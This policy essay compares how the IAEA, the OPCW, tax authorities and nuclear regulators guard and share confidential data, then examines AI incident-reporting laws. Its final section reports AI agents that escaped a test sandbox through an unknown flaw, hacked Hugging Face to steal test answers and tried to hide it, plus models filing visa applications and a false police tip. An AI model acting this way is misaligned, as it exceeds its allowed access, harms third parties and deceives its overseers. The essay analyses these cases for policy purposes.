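The IAEA gives its procedures as the main reason to trust its conclusions. For each state, a group of staff works out how the state could obtain enough material for a weapon and how long each route would take. They call a route near-term if it would take two years or less and long-term if it would take at least five. Shorter routes and those that involve more sensitive material get more inspection. To make the estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times.

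Committees drawn from several departments regularly review the evaluation of each state, and temporary teams review a selection of these evaluations again every year. Auditors check parts of the safeguards department's work against international quality standards. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its revised planning method to 45 states, and it describes the results as "consistent, well documented, and reproducible".

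These checks should catch an analyst's careless mistakes, but they are less likely to catch a bias that the whole organisation shares, because the reviewers work there too. No outside body can repeat the IAEA's evaluation of a state, because outsiders can't see the files. Drug agencies, by contrast, can search the same reports as the staff in Uppsala and could notice a signal that the staff missed.

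A better reason to trust the IAEA is that it sometimes refuses to give a conclusion. Its approval would mean little if it approved every state every year, but it refused to give a conclusion for Iran and for the 15 states with outdated protocols, including some that nobody suspects.

The Board also provides some outside scrutiny. Its members include rivals and friends of the states under inspection, so some member will probably object if a finding is too lenient or too harsh. But governments also object to accurate findings they dislike, and they see the IAEA's reports rather than its raw measurements. Letting outside experts read a few complete files each year would be a stronger check, but states would have to agree to it, and more people would be able to leak the information.

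Some outsiders complain that even the detailed reports contain too little. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a think tank, wrote that the June 2026 report on Iran contained much less detail about the location of enriched uranium than Rafael Grossi, the Director General, had given in interviews. If so, the Board learned less from the restricted report than journalists had learned from Grossi, even though the system is designed to keep information from the public.

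### How restricted reports reach the press

On 4 June 2026, the IAEA sent its Board two confidential reports before its meeting the following week. Reuters saw both that day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) also drew on a confidential report that day. The Board lifted the restriction on the Iran report on 10 June. In November, Reuters again saw a confidential report on Iran on the day the IAEA released it, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

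The leaks are well documented, but the news stories do not show who was responsible, and there are many possible sources. In its 2021 complaint, Iran said that more than 1,000 people from all the member states could open such reports on a website called GovAtom, and that some still had active accounts after leaving their countries' missions.

With that many readers, leaks are likely even if nearly everyone is discreet. If each of 1,000 users independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If only one person from each of the 35 Board members could open the report, the chance would fall to about 3%. In practice each government would need more than one reader, and those closest to the dispute may be the most likely to leak, but a shorter list would still reduce the risk.

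The documents leaked to reporters were reports to the Board, not inspectors' files or plant designs, and the leaks are no evidence that anyone broke into the isolated network. But they did let journalists and their sources shape the public debate before the Board met.

### What Iran complained about in 2021

Iran has objected to these leaks for more than twenty years. In a September 2005 letter to the IAEA, it complained that Western media always obtained the Director General's reports before the Board met. Iran repeated this complaint in its 2021 letter and added several others.

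Iran's first complaint is that the IAEA's reports are too detailed. Iran cites a technical annex to its agreement that lets the IAEA publish amounts of material in "effective kilograms" and a list of facilities. Iran says the reports instead give quantities in grams and describe how plants are built and run.

The effective kilogram gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 shows what this unit would conceal. The table covers the uranium held as UF6, a gas compound, which made up most of the stockpile. Each batch is counted at its upper limit of enrichment.

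| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 15 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 7 |
| 60% | 440.9 | 159 |
| Total | 9,040.5 | 182 |

If the IAEA published only the total, readers would see 182 effective kilograms. A country with 73 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%, which is suitable for power stations, would have the same total. But uranium enriched to 60% is much closer to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. Separate totals for each type of material would reveal more, but the Board could hardly judge the danger without the enrichment levels.

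The agreement lets the IAEA give the Board specific information "to the extent necessary". Iran argues that such detail isn't necessary, but in November 2025 the Board instructed the Director General to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. It seems right for the Board to decide what it needs to know, although this gives the state under inspection little protection from a hostile majority.

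Iran has a stronger case on distribution and publication. Paragraph 5 mentions the Board but not the rest of the membership, so it doesn't seem to justify giving every member state access through GovAtom. It also requires the consent of the state concerned before the Board publishes even a summary, so on a literal reading the Board needs Iran's agreement to make a report on its nuclear material public. The best counterargument is that the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. That would justify informing governments, but not necessarily the public.

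Iran's accusation against former staff is the hardest to assess. In the letter, Iran names a former head of the safeguards department and demands an investigation, but does not say what the person disclosed.

The letter ends with 13 requests. Iran wanted to approve reports before publication, limit their distribution to Board members and send a delegation to see how the IAEA protects its information. It also suggested a commission to monitor confidentiality and settle disputes about it, like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The IAEA circulated the letter "for information", without attaching a reply. Its general account of classification, access controls and training comes closest to an answer. It covers hackers and careless employees, but not Iran's complaint about diplomats who have passwords.

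### The attacks and the end of most inspections

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA replied that restarting inspections was urgent and that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

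Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical steps in Cairo in September 2025. On 20 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding detailed reports, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In January 2026 the IAEA warned that, without reports and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The United States and Israel began further attacks on 28 February. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station from 1 to 3 June, but Iran had not let them into any of its other declared sites. The IAEA could no longer state the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

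Iranian officials have made much graver accusations than those in the 2021 letter. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Ten days later Esmaeil Baghaei, a foreign ministry spokesman, blamed the repeated early leaks on American and European pressure and called them an intentional flaw in the IAEA's management. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

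The early leaks did happen, but neither news report offers evidence that the IAEA's management intended them or that Grossi gave anything to a foreign military. Iran's ambassador in Vienna has also pointed out that the first attack came one day after the Board's 2025 resolution (Najafi, 2026, *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*). That timing isn't evidence that Israel used the IAEA's information. The plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public knowledge for well over a decade, so nobody needed a leak to find them. Details of their interiors would have been more useful to an attacker, and the public record does not show where the attackers got those details.

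The IAEA would struggle to disprove an accusation of leaking a file, even a false one, because it might have to show outsiders who had opened the file and what was in it. An independent body with access to the logs could investigate without publishing them, which is a good argument for the commission that Iran proposed.

Better secrecy alone would probably not have brought the inspectors back. In February 2026 Iran said it was not resuming normal safeguards because of the attacks and continuing threats, and the passages that the IAEA quotes do not mention leaks. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed.

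### Intelligence supplied by member states

The Statute encourages members to give the IAEA any information they think would help it, which can include intelligence about another country. The secrecy rules forbid the IAEA from telling the member that supplied the information anything in return, but that member can sometimes learn something from what the IAEA does next.

Suppose country X sends the IAEA a satellite photograph of an unmarked building in country Y and suggests that it contains centrifuges. If Y has already declared the building as a storehouse, the IAEA may do nothing. If Y has not declared it, the IAEA may ask for a visit, and the request may appear in a report to the Board, where X has a seat. X can then infer that Y probably had not declared the building, even though no one has broken a rule. Y is also answering questions that seem to come from an enemy, and will wonder what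 the enemy is getting in return.

This suspicion can weaken confidence even if nobody misuses the declared data. Only some governments have good intelligence services, and they mostly watch their rivals, so most tips are likely to come from the same few states and lead the IAEA to question the same few rivals. In June 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States praised the IAEA's "professional, independent, and impartial work" in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). This praise is unlikely to reassure Iran, because one of the four countries had bombed its plants.

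The IAEA has to look for undeclared material, so it should not refuse all intelligence. Commercial satellite images can partly replace intelligence, and the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 of them in 2025. In February 2026 it told Iran that such images showed regular vehicle traffic near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. Iran could buy similar images and check the claim itself, which it could not do with a secret source.

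The IAEA could also publish how many tips it receives from governments each year and how many lead to a visit, without naming the countries. But in a year with only two or three visits, the states concerned could probably work out which visits the figures referred to.

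## Chemical-weapons declarations, tax records and nuclear event reports

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has a commission to settle disputes over confidentiality, which Iran used as a model, and a detailed written procedure for investigating leaks. Tax authorities put more effort into prevention, and check a country's secrecy law and computer security before they send it any data. Nuclear regulators tell one another about mishaps at their own plants so that other plants can avoid similar ones.

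### From a chemical plant to The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states. It covers ordinary industry as well as weapons, because many chemicals that could go into a weapon also have peaceful uses. It lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, which have hardly any peaceful use, while factories often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also declare themselves.

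In the United Kingdom, private plants submit declarations to a national authority inside an energy ministry. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), this authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year. The law requires these organisations to respond and to admit OPCW inspectors. The authority then sends a national declaration to the OPCW in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year.

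Most of the organisations do not appear individually in the national declaration. In 2025, 253 organisations reported quantities of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals that were too small to need their own declaration, and the authority passed these on only in aggregate. Nine organisations made full declarations for Schedule 2 chemicals and 66 made them for other organic chemicals. None made a full declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals.

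When one member state exports a listed chemical to another, both should declare the shipment, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 larger transfers declared for 2023, or 70%. This shows how inconsistent data can be even when a treaty requires them, but it is poor evidence of smuggling, since a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January could presumably cause a discrepancy. The drug-safety database in Uppsala has no second declaration to compare, so similar errors there would be harder to notice.

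The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024. It visited 137 of the 4,441 inspectable plants in the "other organic chemicals" group. At that rate, the average plant would wait 32 years for a visit. In 108 of the 200 inspections, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration.

### The Confidentiality Annex

The basic secrecy rules are in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General thinks a leak could damage that state or the working of the Convention. The OPCW may publish general information when its governing bodies allow it, but it needs the consent of the state concerned to publish anything else. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons has asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, so the annual report calls it "a State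 Party".

OPCW (2006) sets out three levels of classification in its confidentiality policy, which the members revised again in 2017.

| Level | Expected harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the Convention | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished production technology |
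| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, lists of customers |

A state that gives the OPCW a document chooses its classification level. The level only determines how carefully readers must handle the document, and a state can't use it to keep its annual declaration from other members. The OPCW routinely gives members these declarations so that each government can judge whether the others are complying. The IAEA, by contrast, may not pass one state's declarations to another.

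This openness among members means many governments have to keep the same secrets. The OPCW recorded ten incidents of member states mishandling confidential information in 2024, down from 25, after it trained national officials.

Every OPCW job description must specify what confidential information the job requires. The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential files about activities there. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, although the annex's ban on disclosure has no end date.

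The annex also protects plants' confidential information during inspections. When inspectors visit a pesticide factory to check that it isn't making a nerve agent, for example, the state can point out sensitive equipment or documents that have nothing to do with the inspection. A diagram of the production process can stay on site in a locked cabinet, as sensitive nuclear designs can. If the inspectors happen to see an irrelevant customer list, they must not record it. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW should, where it can, store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

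The OPCW can also share confidential information with another international organisation. Its Director-General must first confirm that the recipient can protect the information, and the two must agree on how it will be handled. The state concerned can consent to the release; otherwise, member states decide through the OPCW's governing bodies. The OPCW can limit access to the length of a meeting, show a document only on a screen, or ask the recipient to destroy its copy after a set period. For example, under a memorandum of understanding, OPCW investigators pass information on chemical attacks in Syria to a UN-created body that helps prosecutors build cases.

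### What happens after a leak at the OPCW

The Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication that someone has broken the secrecy rules, or if a member state alleges it. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure counts as a violation even if no outsider sees the file. The investigators write a full report for the people and states involved and an edited one that any member state can request. If they have not finished within three months, the Director-General should report on progress and explain the delay.

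The Director-General can discipline current staff and withdraw some financial entitlements from former staff. OPCW employees normally have immunity from national courts for what they do in their jobs. The Director-General may waive that immunity after a serious breach, if the investigation has established who was responsible and the leak caused damage, and a national court could then try the case. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable formula this way would have no claim against it.

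The rules are weaker when a government is responsible for a breach. It must help the investigation and take appropriate legal action at home, which in effect means punishing its own officials. The Director-General may also take the matter to the Executive Council, a governing body made up of member states. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, a blog post, Russia secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's report on samples from the Skripal poisoning in England, and its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, quoted from it at a news conference. The post also reports that Russian agents were caught trying to hack into the OPCW's wifi. A member state may therefore try to steal confidential information beyond what it is entitled to see.

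Disputes between a state and the OPCW go to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of five world regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to this in advance.

By 2016, nearly two decades after the commission's creation, nobody had asked it to settle a dispute (OPCW, 2016). It was still preparing with a mock dispute in 2024, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). Perhaps there have been few disputes, or perhaps governments see little point in asking for a report that the other side can ignore. Either way, the commission's record gives little support to the idea that a similar body could have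 settled Iran's quarrel with the IAEA.

### The investigation into the Douma leak

The OPCW has used its investigation procedure at least once, after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. In March 2019 its fact-finding mission concluded that a toxic chemical containing chlorine had probably been used, according to the 2020 news report *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. That May, a website published an unofficial engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in the town, and critics used it to challenge the OPCW's conclusion.

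The OPCW's Director-General opened an investigation in July 2019, put the deputy Director-General in charge and appointed outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB drive. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to the two suspects, both former inspectors, as A and B.

Inspector A wrote the assessment. The investigators found that A had shown it to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it. A had also enlisted university professors to help, against instructions, and given them a drive containing Highly Protected documents. Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected information with its staff. Both inspectors refused to cooperate with the investigation.

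The OPCW called the breaches deliberate and serious. But after seven months it did not have enough evidence to conclude that either inspector had sent the assessment to the website, and it could not say who was behind the publication that had prompted the investigation. It promised more training and a review of its rules, and it did not mention a waiver of immunity in its report.

One of the two inspectors, Brendan Whelan, appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. Whelan (2026) wrote that after six years of litigation the tribunal had ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction and pay damages. Whelan has an interest in how people read the ruling, but Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), a critical account, confirms the order to pay. It rejects the claim that the ruling proves the attack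 was staged. The ruling concerned an employee's sanction, so it can't settle what happened in Douma.

The case exposes a conflict of interest in the procedure. The leaked document cast doubt on the OPCW's own work, yet the OPCW's Director-General appointed the investigators and decided on the sanctions. Hiring outside investigators reduced this conflict, but the tribunal's review was more independent and came years later.

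### Checking tax offices before sending them data

Under the Common Reporting Standard, a bank tells its own tax authority about accounts held by people who live abroad, and each year that authority passes the details to the countries where those people live. Nobody needs to suspect tax evasion first, whereas a securities regulator would need to suspect an offence. There is no central pool of data. According to Tax Notes, more than 100 jurisdictions agreed to start exchanging data by 2018 with all interested partners that met the standards on confidentiality and proper use.

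The Global Forum, an international body for tax transparency, decides which countries meet those standards. Its assessors look at a country's secrecy law, the penalties for breaking it and the security of the tax office's systems. The law must meet the terms of a multilateral tax convention. International Tax Review's *Exchange of tax and financial information in Bulgaria* explains that a country must keep the data it receives as secret as data it obtains under its own law. The receiving country must also guard against breaches of the sending country's law on personal data.

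OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) describes two rounds of checks. The first comes before a country receives any data, and some countries have had to carry out an action plan before passing. The second comes once data are arriving, when assessors can examine the systems in use. IOSCO, by comparison, only checks whether a securities regulator has the necessary legal powers.

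Despite these checks, a hacker stole data from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the media received it in July 2019. Holland & Knight's *CRS Data Breached in Bulgarian Tax Agency Hack* (2019) put the number of people affected at about four million, while Bulgarian National Radio's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures* put it at over five million. Most of them presumably appeared in Bulgaria's own tax and social security records, but the stolen data also included records that other countries had sent. Holland & Knight called it the first leak of its kind under the standard.

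Bulgaria was already receiving data, so it must have passed the first check, but the OECD accepts that no assessment can rule out a breach. The hacker took the data from the Bulgarian agency's systems, not from the network that carries data between countries. Because there is no central pool, the only foreign data at risk were those sent to Bulgaria, whereas someone who broke into a single worldwide database could have taken every country's records.

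The Global Forum suspended exchanges as soon as it learned of the theft, and sent security experts to Bulgaria. It lifted other countries' obligation to send data until Bulgaria had fixed the problems and passed a review. BNR mentions only Germany and Singapore as having suspended part of their exchange. Both accounts could be accurate if other countries could still send data but no longer had to. Bulgaria's data protection commission fined the agency €2.5 million, and the agency appealed.

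The OECD set conditions for ending the suspension but no date. In November 2024 Bulgaria signed an agreement to exchange data on crypto-assets, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Joins Multilateral Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Tax Information* (2024). At the same Global Forum meeting, its finance minister opened a panel on confidentiality and data protection, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Finance. The other members had evidently accepted Bulgaria as a partner again by then, but neither announcement gives the date the suspension ended. A public notice with that date and a list of the repairs would have helped other tax offices learn from the breach.

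Suspending data sharing is a stronger response to a careless government than anything in the OPCW's rules, because the country loses data it wants. But Bulgarian residents who hide money abroad are less likely to be caught while the suspension lasts. Suspension also doesn't help the people whose records have already leaked.

### Reports of mishaps at nuclear plants

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which collects reports of safety-related events at nuclear power plants. Unlike the IAEA's safeguards work, it does not involve inspecting or judging the country.

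Each participating country designates authorised users, who submit its reports and pass on what they learn from others. The IAEA intends the system for regulators, utilities, equipment suppliers, research institutes and technical universities. This is an unusually wide group for confidential regulatory data, and it includes companies that may compete with one another. The users meet regularly to discuss events.

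A report typically describes what happened, what caused it, how serious it was or could have become, and what the plant changed afterwards. Suppose a backup generator fails to start during a test because of a faulty relay. The plant still has its normal power supply, so nobody is in danger. But if the plant's regulator reports the fault, operators elsewhere can check whether they have the same relay. Without the report, one of them might discover the fault only when its normal supply failed and it needed the generator.

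The public gets the lessons much later, in summary volumes. The first covered events from 1996 to 1999. The seventh, *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience from the IAEA/NEA International Reporting System* (NEA and IAEA, 2020), came out two years after the previous edition. It covers events from 2015 to 2017 and groups the lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight.

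| Period of events | Reports | Year of public summary | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | About 240 | 2018 | 3 to 7 years |
| 2015–2017 | 246 | 2020 | 2 to 6 years |

The delay doesn't necessarily make the plants less safe, since authorised users don't have to wait for the summary. It matters more to journalists and independent researchers, who may not learn about a recurring fault until after the industry has dealt with it or should have done so.

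The 246 reports average 82 a year. With roughly 450 reactors in the world at the time, that is one report per reactor every five or six years. Far more than that must go wrong, but regulators deliberately leave out many events because the system is for those that matter to safety and have lessons for others, and too many trivial reports would make the useful ones hard to find. However, an outsider can't tell whether a regulator left out an event because it was trivial or because it was embarrassing.

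The rules give regulators wide discretion over what they share. The OECD recommends that its members require their authorities to exchange information on incidents, but "in accordance with their own rules". The two agencies could estimate how much is missing by checking which of a country's published event reports reached the international system.

Regulators have several reasons to report bad news about the plants they oversee. They want to receive reports from others, and a country that never contributed would look bad at the users' meetings. The failure is usually the operator's, so a regulator that reports it can show that it noticed and acted. Regulators can also be franker because the readership is restricted. Finally, every regulator benefits when plants in other countries are safe, because a serious accident in one country can turn voters against nuclear power in another, as happened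 in Germany after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

These reasons are weakest when the regulator itself made the mistake, for instance by approving a bad repair. The worst gaps are probably in these cases, and no other body inspects the plant on the system's behalf to find them.

| | Chemical weapons | Tax data | Nuclear events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | National authorities, which declare to the OPCW | Tax authorities, from banks | Users designated by each country |
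| Who sees | OPCW staff who need the information; all member states for annual declarations | The tax authority where the account holder lives | Authorised users, who pass reports on within the nuclear industry and research bodies |
| What is published | General figures; more if the state concerned consents | Nothing about individual accounts | Summaries of lessons, years later |
| What follows a leak | Investigation, discipline and possibly a waiver of immunity; a commission for disputes | Suspension until the country fixes its security and passes a review | Probably a matter for the country responsible |

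## What AI regulators hold and whom the law lets them tell

Nuclear regulators can warn one another about a faulty relay because each hears about faults at its own plants. AI regulators are only beginning to hear about faults in AI systems. The European Union and California already require incident reports from frontier developers, New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027, and the US federal government is still designing a process. A breach in July 2026 is the best test so far of what these authorities learn and whom they may tell.

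### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the company had been testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

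The breach injured nobody, did limited financial damage and involved a model that was not yet on the market. Disclosure laws cover such a breach poorly because lawmakers wrote them mostly for harm that has already happened.

### What developers owe the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter ones for the most capable of these, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. Providers must also tell national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

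A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results, according to the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think it arguably does not. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report this breach but future incidents may escape the duty. OpenAI told the AI Office anyway, so nobody has had to settle the question. A less cooperative company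 could use the same doubt as a reason not to report.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

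In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and asked for more, covering security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

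The AI Office may therefore soon hold more confidential material on frontier models than any other regulator, but it may not have enough staff to analyse it all. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Article 73 separately requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* describes an effort to align these reports with a common framework from the OECD. That could eventually give AI incident reports a shared format, as E2B does for drug reports.

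### What Article 78 permits

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act covers confidentiality. The first of its five paragraphs requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security, among other things.

The second paragraph lets authorities request only data that are strictly necessary for their work, and requires them to delete the data once they no longer need them for the original purpose. This protects companies but makes it harder to study trends. The drug-safety database in Uppsala has reports going back to 1968, but a researcher who asked in 2035 about AI incidents in 2026 might find that the AI Office had deleted the files to comply with the law.

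The third paragraph resembles originator consent but is weaker, because the authority that supplied the information has only a right to be consulted. It is also narrower, since it applies only to certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only when disclosure would endanger security. It would rarely matter for frontier models, because their developers report directly to the AI Office. The fourth paragraph preserves any existing rights and duties of authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders.

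The fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, if three conditions hold. The exchange must be necessary, it must be consistent with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The UN's scientific panel doesn't fit this description because it regulates nothing and does not belong to a third country. The team behind the International AI Safety Report fails for the same reasons. Article 78 allows "multilateral" arrangements, which more than two parties may sign, but the recipients must still be regulators. Even the UK AI Security Institute is a doubtful case. It is part of a foreign government, but its job is to test models, and a cautious lawyer in Brussels might say that a testing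 body is not a regulatory authority.

Article 78 names no international body, whereas the EU's law on drug reports names the WHO.

Assessment bodies can still get some of this information. The secrecy rules bind the authorities, so a developer is still free to send the UN panel the same document it sent the AI Office. The AI Office could probably also share findings that nobody could use to work out a trade secret or a security weakness.

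It is unclear whether any foreign regulator can use the gateway yet. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena described confidentiality agreements as something the EU and other countries could create. They warned that setting up a shared system would have upfront costs, but thought it worthwhile because the AI Office would soon receive information that mattered to public safety in the United States.

### California's short list of recipients

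California requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These rules are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, part of a law known as SB 53 (text reproduced by Counsel Stack).

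The state's reporting form is required to cover only four things: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A securities regulator's request for a single broker's records contains more detail.

The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients includes no foreign regulator or international body. The section doesn't expressly forbid sending a report abroad, but lawyers often treat such lists as complete, so an official who sent one abroad would be taking a risk.

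A report could perhaps reach a foreign government through the US federal government. The section does not specify what the federal government may use a report for, or require it to ask California before sharing the report with others. Other federal secrecy laws would still apply.

Large developers must also send the Office confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries may be more useful to an assessment body than incident reports, because outsiders know little about internal use. But the list of material that the Office may pass on does not include them, and the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions hard to understand. They argue that internal use is among the most likely sources of information about national security, and that the federal government is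 better placed than a state agency to handle such information.

All these reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by filing a request. The public should still get some information, because each year from 1 January 2027 the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor a report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, lists the first one as due that day.

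A report of a critical safety incident may be short. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, according to Arnold and Llerena. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face breach meets some of these criteria. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone, but investigators later found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done, according to a report that Lim and Kok cite. The case is weakest on the link to catastrophe. California officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident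 Reporting Regimes*.

Arnold and Llerena object that such a test is circular, because a company has to report an incident only if it shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but authorities need the report to work out whether it does. The objection seems right, and the problem is easy to fix, since a form this short takes a company almost no effort to fill in.

The annual report could also shrink if the Office lets developers comply with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, which it may do even if that rule doesn't require them to tell California anything. Incident reports might then go only to the federal government, leaving California with little to aggregate.

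### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, they shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout had clearly met that definition by the end of November 2026, so the two states will learn sooner about the same very small set of events. Arnold and Llerena use Illinois as their example of a state agency where useful information could end up inaccessible to others.

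### Washington's process without a statute

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires developers to report when a model escapes their control. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI that would include reporting, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

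The administration moved faster than Congress after Anthropic reported embarrassing incidents in October. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, and another incident involved a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's AI task force, responded that immediate disclosure was "not optional". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the leaders named no penalty for a company that doesn't disclose an incident.

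At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a reporting system. It gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

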